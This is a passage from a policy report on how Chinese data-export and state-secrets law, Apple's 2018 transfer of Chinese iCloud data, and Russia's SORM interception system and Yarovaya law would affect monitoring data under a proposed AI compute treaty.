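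Free trade zones may also publish "negative lists" of data that need approval before export. Data not on a zone's list can leave without an assessment, contract or certificate. By April 2025, zones in five places had lists covering 17 sectors, including cars, medicines, aviation and seeds. China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026) explains that the benefit depends on the industry and the type of data. A data centre would benefit only if its zone had a list for its sector.

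### State secrets and "work secrets"

Data that count as state secrets also fall under a separate law, which China revised in February 2024 with effect from 1 May. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* defines state secrets as matters with a vital bearing on national security and interests, identified by legal procedures, that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. The categories in Article 13 include science and technology, and secrets that China has promised foreign parties it will keep. A treaty confidentiality clause written to protect companies might therefore help bring monitoring data under this law.

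Officials sometimes classify information after it has left the country. Zhong Lun describes how a former manager of a seed company, surnamed Zhu, sold five types of parent rice seed to a foreign buyer. Secrecy officials later classified the seeds as intelligence, and in January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced Zhu to a year and a half in prison. Chip data are at least as relevant to national security as rice seed, so an engineer who reported undeclared chips would run the same risk.

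Article 64 of the revision also introduced "work secrets", meaning information that state agencies and related bodies produce or obtain in their duties and that isn't a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. These bodies must protect it, and separate rules are to govern how it is handled. Many foreign businesses feared the article would be used against them, but Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that it is aimed at officials, that a 2005 law on civil servants already used the term, and that the United States has a similar category called controlled unclassified information. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise found that the revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. However, WilmerHale's *China Revised the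 State Secrets Law* (2024) points out that every business and citizen has a duty to protect state secrets.

Geotechnopolit is probably right about ordinary companies, but the same reasoning is a problem for the compute registry. A ministry would compile the registry in the course of its duties, so the registry would fit the definition of a work secret almost exactly, even if nobody classified it as a state secret.

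### One month of records from the example site

The legal treatment of camera and meter readings sent from the example site to the treaty body's headquarters abroad would depend partly on who collected them. Article 39's storage duty covers data that an operator of critical infrastructure collects or generates. If the operator owned the instruments and the authorities had designated the site as critical infrastructure, a copy would have to stay in China. If the treaty body owned them, the storage duty arguably wouldn't apply. The Data Security Law would still cover the export of important data, because its Article 31 extends the export rules to everyone else who collects such data in China.

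The footage is personal information because it shows technicians' faces. A site like this probably employs hundreds of people, far below the volumes that trigger an assessment for an ordinary company. But faces may count as sensitive information, and the operator would then need a standard contract with the treaty body or a certificate. If the site were critical infrastructure, the footage would generally need a full assessment.

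The network readings are harder to classify because their status depends on catalogues that ministries and regions write. Regulators in telecommunications, finance and the car industry have issued criteria for their own sectors, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime*. For the car industry, an export list published by the Beijing Municipal Government treats several kinds of data about the critical infrastructure behind connected cars as important: system configurations, network topology, traffic monitoring, undisclosed purchases of equipment and lists of major customers. It also covers large-scale supply-chain data, including data on chips. The list doesn't apply to AI data centres, but a ministry that copied its approach would classify the network readings as important, along with the site's own chip list and probably its workload declarations. Power and heat readings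 have no obvious counterpart on the list.

Vague categories can block data exports that nobody meant to block. In January 2026, eight government departments issued a guide to car data exports. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *行稳致远* that the industry needed one because earlier rules had defined some important data by type alone, without thresholds. Companies with good business reasons therefore struggled to export data that had little to do with national security. An AI treaty would presumably start without such a guide for data centres.

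The government itself would send the compute registry, so no operator would apply to the CAC. The ministry that compiled the registry would decide whether it was a work secret or should become a state secret. The ministry might also consider the "core data" label, since the registry would be a national list of AI chips. The table shows the likely result for each record.

| Record | Likely class | Who decides | Approval for transfer to the treaty body |
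|---|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Personal information, perhaps sensitive | The operator, unless the authorities designate the site as critical infrastructure | Contract or certificate for an ordinary site; CAC assessment for critical infrastructure |
| Network readings | Probably important data | The sector ministry or the region | CAC assessment, once the authorities have notified the operator or published the category |
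| Power and heat readings | Ordinary data, unless a catalogue lists them | The sector ministry or the region | None at first |
| The site's own chip list | Probably important data | The sector ministry or the region | CAC assessment, as for network readings |
| National compute registry | Work secret, state secret or core data | The compiling ministry and the secrecy authorities | Clearance within the government |

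The operator might at first lawfully send most of the readings without asking for approval, because no ministry would have classified them yet. That would change once a ministry notified the operator that it had classified them.

### Is the treaty body a foreign law enforcement body?

The wording of Article 36 probably doesn't cover the treaty body. The article refers to "foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities" (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021), and the Chinese word for "foreign", *waiguo*, literally means a foreign country. An international organisation that China belongs to is not an authority of a foreign country. Its inspectors check whether governments comply with the treaty and have no role in prosecutions.

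Lawyers have warned against relying on a narrow reading of Article 36. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) says the approval requirement might extend even to foreign parties who collect evidence for civil disputes. If the article can cover private litigants, it might also cover a body that investigates treaty breaches.

The case for applying Article 36 of the Data Security Law is stronger under MIRI's draft treaty, because the US government would receive all the treaty body's data. American investigators could use serial numbers in the compute registry to identify chips that had reached China in breach of US export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably describe such a transfer as giving data to foreign law enforcement through an intermediary. Negotiators could address this by barring the use of treaty data in prosecutions and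 export control cases, or by having China approve the transfers in advance, which Article 36 allows. The export assessment would still apply even if the transfers were clearly exempt from Article 36.

### How often the CAC refuses

In the first year, delay was a bigger problem than refusal. Lawyers told ION Analytics that about 40 to 50 companies had final approval by mid-August 2023, out of an estimated 3,000 applications to provincial regulators. *China yet to approve around 75% of data export applications*, in China Economic Review, summarises a Financial Times report that put the approved share much higher, at about a quarter. The two figures may count applications at different stages, but by either measure most applicants were still waiting.

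Results improved after the 2024 rules. By December 2024 the CAC had carried out 285 assessments, and 27 applications (9.5%) had failed, according to EMEA Tribune's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*. Online applications took less than 30 working days. Applications involving important data failed more often. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, of which 44 involved important data, and seven of those 44 (15.9%) failed.

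The figures for individual items are more worrying for a treaty. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325, so it held back 184, or 36%. Applications averaged about 12 items each, so the seven that failed would account for only around 80 of the 184. Unless those seven were unusually large, the CAC must have removed many items from applications it otherwise approved. A treaty body might likewise receive the power readings but not the network traffic data it needs to tell training from other work.

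These statistics come from the regulator and cover completed assessments, so they leave out companies that never applied. They are also a poor guide to how often the regulator would refuse exports of treaty data, which would be more sensitive than most commercial files but which China would have promised to deliver. Operators do have reason to take the rules seriously. The travel company Ctrip received a 10 million yuan fine for illegally exporting personal data, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026).

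### Access for the host, delay for the treaty body

ODNI's bulletin claims that the Cybersecurity Law requires data stored in China to be accessible to Chinese intelligence services, and that the Data Security Law allows Beijing to deny data transfers and refuse foreign governments' requests.

Article 30 requires help with lawful activities, but neither it nor Article 39 obliges an operator to give a security service standing access, so the first half of the claim overstates the text. The practical difference is small for any particular record, because the state can demand it under Article 35 and the general duty to assist intelligence work. Localization adds little if a site's operator would keep its files there anyway. It matters more if the treaty's designers try to avoid a local copy, for instance by sending encrypted readings straight to headquarters. An operator of critical infrastructure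 that collected important data this way would also have to store them in China.

The second half is accurate, but China wouldn't need these laws to withhold data. Any government can refuse, though under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot use domestic law to excuse a breach. The laws give China an ordinary procedure that takes time. A ministry classifies the network readings as important, the operator applies to export them, and the CAC asks questions. The treaty body would struggle to distinguish deliberate delay from the caution that commercial applicants meet. Thirty working days is six weeks, long enough for the example site to complete about 72 illegal training runs at 14 hours each. An approval then lasts for years, and the CAC has been extending the period from two years to three, according to Global Times. The risk of delay is therefore greatest at the first application,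 at renewal and whenever a ministry reclassifies something.

The two effects are more serious together, because the head of a city's state security bureau can approve an inspection of readings before the national regulator has cleared them for export. The government would then know which items would incriminate it and could withhold those while releasing the rest.

Negotiators could do more to prevent China from withholding monitoring data than to prevent its security services from accessing it. Other laws and administrative regulations can override Article 39, so the State Council could exempt treaty transfers from the assessment, and the ministries could agree in advance not to reclassify the readings. If the data then stopped, the treaty body could point to a clear breach. Neither step would affect Articles 30 and 35, so the security services could still demand whatever the operator held.

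## Apple's 2018 transfer of Chinese iCloud data

In 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' accounts on iCloud, its online storage service for photos, email, contacts and phone backups, to a state-owned company. Because an operator can hold files without being able to read them, the location of the files mattered less than who could decrypt them. The case shows how a foreign organisation with unusual bargaining power fared when Chinese law required it to store data in China. It involved private customers and no treaty, so anything it suggests about monitoring data is an inference.

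### The handover

Apple said that new Chinese laws required cloud services for Chinese citizens to store data in China and be operated by a Chinese company, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018). The operator requirement goes further than the storage rule in the Cybersecurity Law, which a foreign company could in principle meet with its own building and staff.

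In July 2017 Apple formed a partnership with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) to build a $1 billion data centre in Guizhou, a province in south-west China. GCBD would manage the centre and Apple would provide technical support, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). Apple said it had argued against applying the laws to iCloud but was "ultimately unsuccessful". It said it chose to comply because closing the service would have left Chinese customers with less privacy and security.

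On 10 January 2018 Apple announced that GCBD would run iCloud for mainland customers from 28 February. The change applied to people who had set their country as mainland China, not Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. TechNode (2018) reported that the new contract was between the customer and GCBD, and MacRumors (2018) reported that it gave both Apple and GCBD access to all data on the iCloud servers. By Apple's count, more than 99.9% of users had accepted the terms by late February. That is weak evidence that they approved, because iPhones back up to iCloud by default and the only alternative was to turn iCloud off and keep files on their own devices.

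The handover went ahead on 28 February. The provincial government of Guizhou had set up and funded GCBD in 2014, and Reuters described the company as having close ties to the Chinese government and the Communist Party. Later in 2018, the stored data moved to the Tianyi cloud service of China Telecom, a national state-owned company. Apple told 9to5Mac that it still held the encryption keys and that neither GCBD nor China Telecom had them.

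### Who could decrypt the data

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. *Apple in China*, a post by Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, analysed Apple's announcement. He wrote that Apple probably encrypted everything in iCloud, so the useful question was who held the keys.

Green proposed a "mud puddle test" for whether Apple holds the key to a customer's data. Suppose a customer slips in a puddle, destroys the phone and forgets the password. If Apple's support staff can still restore the data, then Apple has the key. Most of iCloud worked this way in 2018. Apple could decrypt backups, photos, emails, contacts and calendars, and it could be forced to do so. With end-to-end encryption, only the customer's own devices have the keys. Most iCloud data was not protected this way, although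 some reports, including one by The Hacker News (2021), said it was.

The main exception was iCloud Keychain, which stores passwords. Its keys sit in a hardware security module, a sealed device that releases them only to someone who enters the customer's code and erases them after too many wrong guesses. Apple designed the device so that even Apple could not open it. Apple's messaging service is also end-to-end encrypted, so Apple could not intercept messages in transit, but an ordinary iCloud backup could include a copy of them that might be readable.

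Before the transfer, the location of the disks mattered little. Even in the United States, most iCloud files were on servers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which stored them encrypted and did not hold the keys. Green thought GCBD might also store only encrypted files, with the keys staying in the United States. But he doubted that Chinese police would accept having to ask Apple in California for every file, or that Beijing would accept Apple being able to wipe out all Chinese accounts instantly. The alternative was to put the keys in China as well, which would greatly weaken customers' protection. Green complained that Apple had not made clear in its announcement which option it had chosen.

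In February 2018, Apple confirmed that it would keep the encryption keys for Chinese iCloud accounts in China. While the keys were in the United States, any government that wanted the contents of a Chinese account had to go through the American legal system. Moving the keys to China allowed Chinese authorities to use their own legal system instead. Apple said that local authorities would still have to apply to it through the courts, but Chinese legal experts told Reuters that police can issue and execute their own warrants without a court's approval. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center said that police have broad powers to collect evidence even very early in an investigation.

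Apple said that it alone controlled the keys, that the partnership created no "backdoor", and that the keys in China would decrypt only Chinese customers' data, so the authorities could not use them on American accounts. MacRumors (2018) reported that the keys would be on GCBD's servers, which is consistent with Apple's claim if Apple alone could operate them. However, sole control does not protect customers from a lawful demand for their data, because Apple itself has to comply.

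Key custody, meaning the practical power to use a key or to stop others from using it, thus depends at least on where the key is, who can operate the device that holds it, and whose law binds that person. Apple's assurances covered who could operate the device, but the transfer changed where the keys were and whose law bound the operator. Disk location still affects whether a government can delete data or cut off access to them, but a government that seizes a disk without the key gets unreadable files. A government that has the key can read any copy of the data, wherever the original is.

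### GCBD as the company that answers requests

In May 2021 Jack Nicas, Raymond Zhong and Daisuke Wakabayashi published a New York Times investigation that drew on internal Apple documents, court filings and interviews with 17 current and former Apple employees and four security experts. Its most important finding for a treaty was that Chinese authorities now asked GCBD, the new contracting party, for customers' data instead of asking Apple, according to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position*.

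The US legal restriction that mattered was the one on content, such as photos and emails. According to Apple's transparency reports, foreign requests for content must comply with the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, for instance by going through a legal assistance treaty. Apple gives many foreign governments names, addresses and connection records without that step. The New York Times was therefore somewhat too broad when it said that American law had long prohibited American companies from giving data to Chinese law enforcement.

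Under the new contract, a Chinese company supplied the service to the customer and received demands for data. Fortune (2021), summarising the investigation, reported that legal ownership of the data had passed to GCBD. One person who had helped create the arrangement said Apple believed that this shielded it from American law. None of these accounts cites a court ruling that supports that belief, so it is evidence of Apple's reasoning and not of what American law allows. GCBD declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

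Amnesty International had already argued that GCBD would have a legal duty to answer requests in criminal investigations and few, if any, ways to refuse. Any remaining protection for customers would depend on when Apple gave GCBD and the authorities access to decrypted data. If only Apple could use the keys, GCBD would need either Apple's help to produce a readable photo or an Apple-built system that decrypted files on request. Apple did not explain this step in its public assurances about the keys. This is the most important gap in the case, because a system that decrypts automatically would give Apple little chance to refuse.

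The investigation also described a dispute over the keys, which Apple wanted to keep in the United States and Chinese officials wanted in China. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021), the outcome surprised two people from Apple. Two employees said that China would not approve the hardware security modules Apple normally used, made by the French company Thales, so Apple built new devices for China. Green offered two explanations, which could both be true. Chinese officials might not have trusted Western hardware to keep their country's data safe, or they might have thought it would make the data too hard for China to access. Security researchers worried about the new devices' design, while Apple called its encryption in China "more advanced" than what it used elsewhere.

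Fortune (2021) reported that Apple denied ever compromising the security of its users or their data in China or anywhere else. Apple also said it was following local law, as it does in other countries. Axios' *Apple faces dilemma over Chinese censorship and surveillance* (2021) noted that Chinese law requires giving the government access to a great deal of user content. Apple's replies do not contradict the main findings, because it could protect its servers from hackers and still have to decrypt files for the police.

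Apple's precautions suggest that it did not fully trust the site. According to 9to5Mac (2021), internal documents described a Chinese network that Apple would set up, manage and monitor separately, with no route to its networks abroad. Two engineers said this was meant to stop a security breach in China from spreading. Apple replied that it kept all third parties off its internal network, and that the Chinese data centres effectively belonged to the Chinese government.

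### Disclosures before and after

From mid-2013 to mid-2017, Apple received 176 requests from Chinese authorities for account data and gave them no content. Over the same period, it gave American authorities content in 2,366 of 8,475 cases. Apple began giving Chinese authorities content after the transfer. In the first half of 2019, it did so for one of their 25 requests, according to TechNode (2020). Apple's transparency reports for late 2020, early 2023, late 2024 and late 2025 show a much larger increase since then.

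| Period | Account requests from mainland China | Accounts named | Requests challenged or rejected | Requests where Apple reported giving content | Share with content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2020 | 35 | 90 | 1 | 3 | 9% |
| January–June 2023 | 104 | 636 | 11 | 8 | 8% |
| July–December 2024 | 468 | 2,711 | 6 | 103 | 22% |
| July–December 2025 | 441 | 2,461 | 3 | 293 | 66% |

Between late 2024 and late 2025, the number of requests fell slightly, but the number that yielded content almost tripled. The reports give no reason. Chinese police may have started asking for different things, or the process for answering their requests may have changed.

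Comparison with other places is more informative. In late 2025, Germany made 3,121 account requests and received content in two cases, while Japan made 843 and received none. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, whose users Apple had left out of the transfer, made 259 in total and also received none. These results would be expected if American law blocks most direct requests for content and the GCBD arrangement avoids that block, but they don't prove it. Brazil received content in 1,942 of its 3,952 requests, and these reports mention no comparable handover there, so a foreign government can evidently get content in other ways too.

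Apple challenged or rejected 0.7% of Chinese requests in late 2025, compared with 18% of American requests and 0.6% of British ones. A low rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that requests were well drafted, that Apple lacked grounds to object, or that it saw no point in objecting.

The figures may also be incomplete. Apple promised in 2018 that its reports would reflect requests for data from the Chinese data centre. The latest report doesn't mention GCBD, though it says Apple's contracts require service providers to meet the same legal standard when governments ask for Apple data. It gives broad ranges for American national security demands in a separate table, but has no such table for Chinese ones. Because the National Intelligence Law imposes a duty of secrecy, demands made under it might never appear in the published totals.

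None of these sources documents bulk access, in which the state would copy everyone's data or search it freely. Apple said in 2018 that it would not respond to bulk requests. It later said that it had received no orders for bulk data, but that statement appears only in the section on American national security, so it does not establish whether China has made such orders. The closest figures to a bulk demand are from early 2019, when the 25 requests named nearly 15,700 accounts, or about 628 each. Apple reported providing content for only one of those requests. By late 2025, the average request named fewer than six accounts.

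The public record shows that the encryption keys moved to China, that authorities direct requests to GCBD, and that Apple now reports providing content in most cases. It doesn't establish that the state can read any account at will. That is an inference from who runs the data center and what Chinese law permits, though it is a reasonable planning assumption for someone with secrets to protect.

### The arrangement in 2026

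The arrangement is still in force. Under Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* dated 14 September 2026, customers contract with AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology, which still uses the abbreviation GCBD. In 2018, they contracted with Guizhou on the Cloud Big Data Industrial Development. The new name was on Apple's support page by May 2021. The terms do not name AIPO Cloud's owners, so reports about the provincial government's ownership in 2018 may not exactly describe the present operator.

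GCBD provides the service, and Apple is treated like an additional party where it gives support. Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing. GCBD may disclose a customer's content to law enforcement or other officials if the law requires it, or if it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to comply with a legal request. The customer also accepts that GCBD may have access to stored data and the right to disclose them under applicable law. The files can be on GCBD's servers or those of other providers.

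Under the 2026 terms, customers can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and stored files. Apple warns that it cannot recover data protected this way. If the feature works in China as the terms describe, neither Apple nor GCBD could decrypt those files for an officer, even though the servers and Apple's other keys are in the country. But the feature protects only customers who turn it on, and the terms are weaker evidence of how the system works than an independent inspection would be.

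### The case as a precedent for treaty data

If the treaty body encrypted the readings from its cameras and meters at the example site so that only its headquarters could decrypt them, it would be in a similar position to Apple before 2018, as a foreign organization holding data about activity in China with the keys abroad. Chinese officials could ask it to use a local operator and to store a copy of the data and the keys in China. They would have some legitimate reasons, since a host state might worry that a foreign body could misuse the data, withhold it or lose it to another country's spies.

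Apple could comply or leave, and leaving would have been very costly. Pixel Envy argued that Apple was powerful enough to delay and to bargain for exceptions, but depended more than any comparable company on a supply chain centred in China. A treaty body would have a different kind of leverage, because under MIRI's draft treaty Beijing would receive registers and inspection results from American sites and could lose them if monitoring in China collapsed. But member governments would probably hesitate to end an arms-control treaty over a dispute about a store of encryption keys. They might instead accept a series of small concessions, each of which looked better than withdrawal.

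A treaty body could also have legal immunity, which Apple lacked. If the immunity covered its equipment and files, Chinese officials could not lawfully compel it to decrypt them. But if the treaty body hired a Chinese company to run its servers, officers could send their demand to that company, just as Chinese police send theirs to GCBD, without formally breaching the immunity. An immunity clause would need to cover contractors and their staff, or the treaty body would have to keep readable data from them.

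Another difference is that China would have consented to the monitoring, which would probably help. Apple was already running iCloud in China when the law changed, and it had to negotiate with customers and a business at stake. Treaty negotiators could settle the location of the keys, the choice of operator and the approval of equipment before any monitoring began, and they would need to settle all three. A clause that named only a storage site would not have prevented iCloud's storage company and contracting company from changing after the original notice.

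Equipment could be the hardest of these to agree on. China's refusal to approve the Thales devices suggests that it might also reject a foreign-made camera or key store, and Green's two explanations would apply again. Even if the host consented to monitoring in general, it would want to know that a sealed device contained no hidden transmitter, and the treaty body would want to know that a device the host had approved or helped to build contained no backdoor.

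A list of chips is also much less personal than someone's photos and emails, so disclosing it would usually do less harm to individuals. The difference is smaller for other treaty records. The biotechnology firm's training code is a trade secret, workload declarations could expose the news organisation's work, and a whistleblower's report is a private message.

Governments also seek hardware records on a much larger scale than messages. In late 2025 mainland China sent Apple 1,260 requests about particular devices, identified by details such as serial numbers. The requests covered 422,030 devices, 79% of the worldwide total, and Apple provided data in response to 94% of them. Apple attributed the high number mainly to tax investigations. The data it provides in such cases can include the customer linked to a device and the device's purchase and repair records. A compute registry would likewise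 link serial numbers to places and, with the operator's files, to customers. Tax, customs and export officials might all want it for reasons other than spying.

The treaty body would have one technical advantage over Apple, because its analysts could work abroad and nobody at the example site would need to decrypt the readings. Apple has to let customers in China open their files and recover lost passwords, which is a reason to keep usable keys close to them. If iCloud Keychain and Advanced Data Protection work in China as Apple describes, Chinese regulators may tolerate some files that the local operator cannot read. Such encryption would protect the treaty body's own sensor data, but not workload declarations, which the operator writes and can keep in readable form, or the compute registry, which a Chinese ministry would compile itself.

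## Russia's SORM interception system and the Yarovaya law

Russia's SORM system (from the Russian for "System for Operative Investigative Activities") gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) direct access to phone calls and internet traffic. Telecom operators must install equipment through which FSB officers can take the data themselves, without sending the company a request as Chinese police do for an iCloud customer's photos. SORM would matter to an AI treaty mainly for data in transit, such as camera footage sent from a Russian data centre to a treaty body abroad. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Russia would have no right to the treaty body's own copy, which would give it a motive to intercept. The Russian rules do not mention AI treaties, so any application to treaty data is an inference.

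### How the equipment works

Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) describes three parts of SORM: hardware and software at the operator's premises, control panels in the security services' offices, and channels that carry data between them. Meduza's *Russia’s surveillance expansion isn’t really about telecoms anymore* describes the operator's part as a server with a dedicated line to FSB equipment. The operator pays for the server. An officer at the control panel enters a phone number, IP address or another identifier, and the server sends back a copy of the matching traffic.

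Operators see little of the interception on their networks. A 1999 communications ministry order, which still applied to mobile networks in 2015, required the equipment to start intercepting within thirty seconds of a command and to hide the results from the operator's staff. The equipment was not allowed to log whom it had intercepted or what it had sent. The operator gave the FSB a password, which the FSB then changed. Officers could choose "total interception", which copied the content of calls and messages, or "statistical monitoring", which collected only metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where).

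The operator also can't easily check what the server does. Recorded Future cites a 2023 US government estimate that the Citadel group of companies had 60–80% of the Russian market for SORM equipment. Ivan Kirsanov, a programmer who worked for a Citadel company until 2024, told the Russian outlet iStories that his job included refining code written by "FSB developers" (Meduza's *He helped build the surveillance system the FSB uses* (2026)).

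SORM has gone through three generations since the early 1990s. SORM-1 covered telephones and SORM-2 added internet traffic. SORM-3 stores metadata about traffic and subscribers for long periods in a searchable database. This lets officers choose a target after the data has been collected, whereas live interception requires them to choose one beforehand. According to one Russian investigative group, officers can search by name, address, phone, email, location or IP address.

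Under compelled access, a company sees the order and can check who signed it, ask for a narrower one, refuse, or go to court. It can also publish how many orders it received and challenged, as Apple does. A Russian telecom operator could not do this for SORM because it never receives the requests. One SORM supplier, quoted by Recorded Future, wrote that the provider "does not know who the special service is following".

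*TMT Legal Digest 2025*, a review by the Russian law firm ALRUD, describes the prosecution of a man for searching for extremist material online. His telecom operator denied having given the FSB his search data, and an FSB official refused to tell the court how the service had intercepted the traffic, citing state secrets. The court still fined him 3,000 roubles. The operator's denial could be true, since the FSB can intercept traffic without the operator handing over any data.

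### What the Yarovaya law requires

In July 2016 Russia adopted a package of counter-terrorism laws named after Irina Yarovaya, a member of parliament who co-wrote it. It required companies to keep their customers' communications so that the security services could search them later. The duties cover telecom operators and "internet communication organisers", which include messaging apps, email services and social networks. *Yarovaya Law and new telecoms data storage requirements* (Medvedev and Goryachev, 2018) describes the rules for telecom operators, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) describes those for internet services.

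| | Telecom operators | Internet services |
|---|---|---|
| Content (text, voice, images, video) | Up to six months, from 1 July 2018 | Six months |
| Metadata | Three years, from 20 July 2016 | One year; three years since 1 January 2026 |
| Place of storage | Russia | Russia |

ALRUD reports that internet services must keep metadata, meaning records about messages and their senders, for a longer period. The six-month limit for message content is unchanged.

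Companies must also give the FSB whatever it needs to decrypt messages. A 2016 FSB order gives internet services ten days to respond to such a demand. The security services must have remote access to the stored data, and the package introduced fines of up to 1 million roubles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A 2018 ministry order required internet services to install equipment that the FSB's control centre can access around the clock and administer itself.

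Russia's register of services with these duties can also include foreign companies. Russia added Apple and Microsoft in November 2026, according to *Russia tightens control over foreign technology* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Costs, delays and compliance

Telecom companies estimated in 2016 that storing the data would cost 5.2 trillion roubles ($66.5 billion), about a third of the Russian state budget, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Few thought Russia could build a surveillance state*. The companies had an obvious reason to estimate high, but they were also clearly not ready. When the content rules took effect, the head of MegaFon, a large mobile operator, said the company lacked the technology and would need five years to introduce the system nationwide (The Moscow Times' *Russia’s ‘Big Brother’ Law Enters Into Force* (2018)).

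Operators were supposed to expand their storage for internet traffic by 15% a year, but the government deferred this requirement during the pandemic, and sanctions later made equipment harder to buy. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian digital rights lawyer, told The Kyiv Independent that the system still could not be called fully built.

Nobody outside the state knows how many operators comply, and the state may not know either. A moratorium on scheduled inspections has kept officials from checking whether operators have installed SORM, according to Meduza's *Russia's digital ministry expands the list of user data* (2026). A new internet provider can currently get a licence by submitting a network plan that shows where the SORM equipment will go. In November 2026 The Moscow Times' Russian service reported a plan to refuse licences to providers that had not connected to SORM. This would hurt small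 providers most, because a basic set of equipment costs at least 5 million roubles (about $64,000), according to an estimate by CNews, a Russian technology site.

The state also has informal ways to press companies. Companies without SORM-3 can't get onto the list of services that keep working during Russia's internet shutdowns, and their employees can't get deferments from military service. Gaps in coverage are therefore most likely among small providers. A data centre the size of the example site would need a high-capacity connection, probably from a large operator, and a treaty body should assume that SORM covers that connection.

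### The court order that nobody has to show

Press accounts of the Yarovaya law disagree about whether the FSB needs a court order to obtain data. The Moscow Times wrote in 2018 that it did, while The Kyiv Independent wrote that companies must hand over data even without one. On paper, Russian law requires a judge's authorisation to intercept communications. The agency submits a reasoned request to a single judge, whose authorisation normally lasts up to six months. In urgent cases officers can start without authorisation, but they must inform a judge within 24 hours and stop after 48 hours if the judge has not agreed.

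The European Court of Human Rights ruled on this system in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* in December 2015. Zakharov, a journalist, could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone, but the Court accepted his case because the surveillance was secret, it could affect any phone user, and Russian law offered no effective way to challenge it. The Court called the requirement for a court order an important safeguard but found that it did not work, and that Russia had breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

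Part of the problem was that the agency could withhold from judges any information about informers, undercover agents or its methods. Notes by Russian district courts showed that requests often arrived without supporting material and that judges never asked for any. Some courts authorised interception of every phone call in the area of a crime.

More seriously, officers did not have to show the order to the operator or anyone else. They were technically able to intercept communications without one, and because the equipment kept no log, a supervisor could not find out afterwards. Prosecutors could inspect the FSB's counter-intelligence interceptions only after an individual complained, but the law did not require anyone to tell people that their communications had been intercepted. Surveillance of a site with foreign inspectors would very likely count as counter-intelligence.

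In 2000 Russia's Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the security services intercept communications without informing operators, and the communications ministry repealed it. The ministry later said the repeal did not require anyone to inform operators. In 2008 the Moscow City Council discussed a proposal to make agencies show operators the court order when they asked for customer information. FSB and interior ministry officials replied that interception orders were classified, and the proposal failed.

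According to *Russia's Big Brother SORM mass surveillance system* (Aris, 2025), Russian courts approved more than 500,000 surveillance requests in 2023 and rejected 272, or about 0.05%. Former FSB officers said that judges usually spent five to fifteen minutes on each request. The low rejection rate is hard to attribute to the quality of the requests when judges decided half a million of them that quickly.

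The figures do show that officers often ask for a court order, even though the equipment would work without one. One reason is that Russian courts are supposed to accept intercepted communications as evidence only if a judge authorised the interception. Courts have not always followed this rule. In a case against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, the court kept in evidence a key recording that officers had made after the order expired. The rule also gives intelligence officers no reason to seek an order when they only want to know what a data centre is doing and don't need evidence for a trial.

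### Telegram's keys

*Podchasov v. Russia* concerned messages that the FSB could intercept but not read. In July 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to provide the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users suspected by the FSB of terrorism-related activities. It cited six court decisions and gave Telegram a week to comply. Telegram refused because the six had used "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, so the company did not have the keys. It argued that it could comply only by building a backdoor that would weaken encryption for every user.

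A Moscow court fined Telegram that December, and another ordered the app blocked in April 2018. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, and 34 others challenged the FSB's order, but the Russian courts held that it did not affect their rights. Telegram was still working in Russia when the European Court ruled in February 2024.

The government's main argument was that terrorists used secret chats, including those who coordinated an attack in St Petersburg in 2017 from abroad. The Court accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim, but it found a violation of Article 8 for three reasons:

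1. The law made companies store everyone's messages, including those of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The Court was "struck by the extremely broad duty of retention".
2. The security services could reach the stored data directly. The government confirmed that the rules on access were the same ones the Court had rejected in *Zakharov*.
3. A duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users. The Court took this to be disproportionate, noting that investigators had other methods, such as examining a suspect's seized phone.

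The third finding does not cover Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats," which use a different kind of encryption, between the customer and the company's servers. Neither side made submissions about this encryption, so the Court left open whether Russia may demand keys that a company holds.

Because the messages were encrypted, the FSB could not read them through direct access and had to fall back on compelling Telegram to help. This required a written order with a deadline, which Telegram could refuse in public.

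### After Russia left the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention that September. The Court can still rule on events before then, so it could decide *Podchasov*. But a Russian law of June 2022 bars enforcement of judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, including *Podchasov*, which became final in May 2024.

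The European Court of Human Rights did little to restrain Russian surveillance even while Russia was under its jurisdiction. Russia adopted the Yarovaya law seven months after *Zakharov*, and Aris found that the judgment led to no substantial reform. An AI treaty therefore could not rely on existing human rights law to restrain the FSB, especially now that Russia has left the court's jurisdiction.

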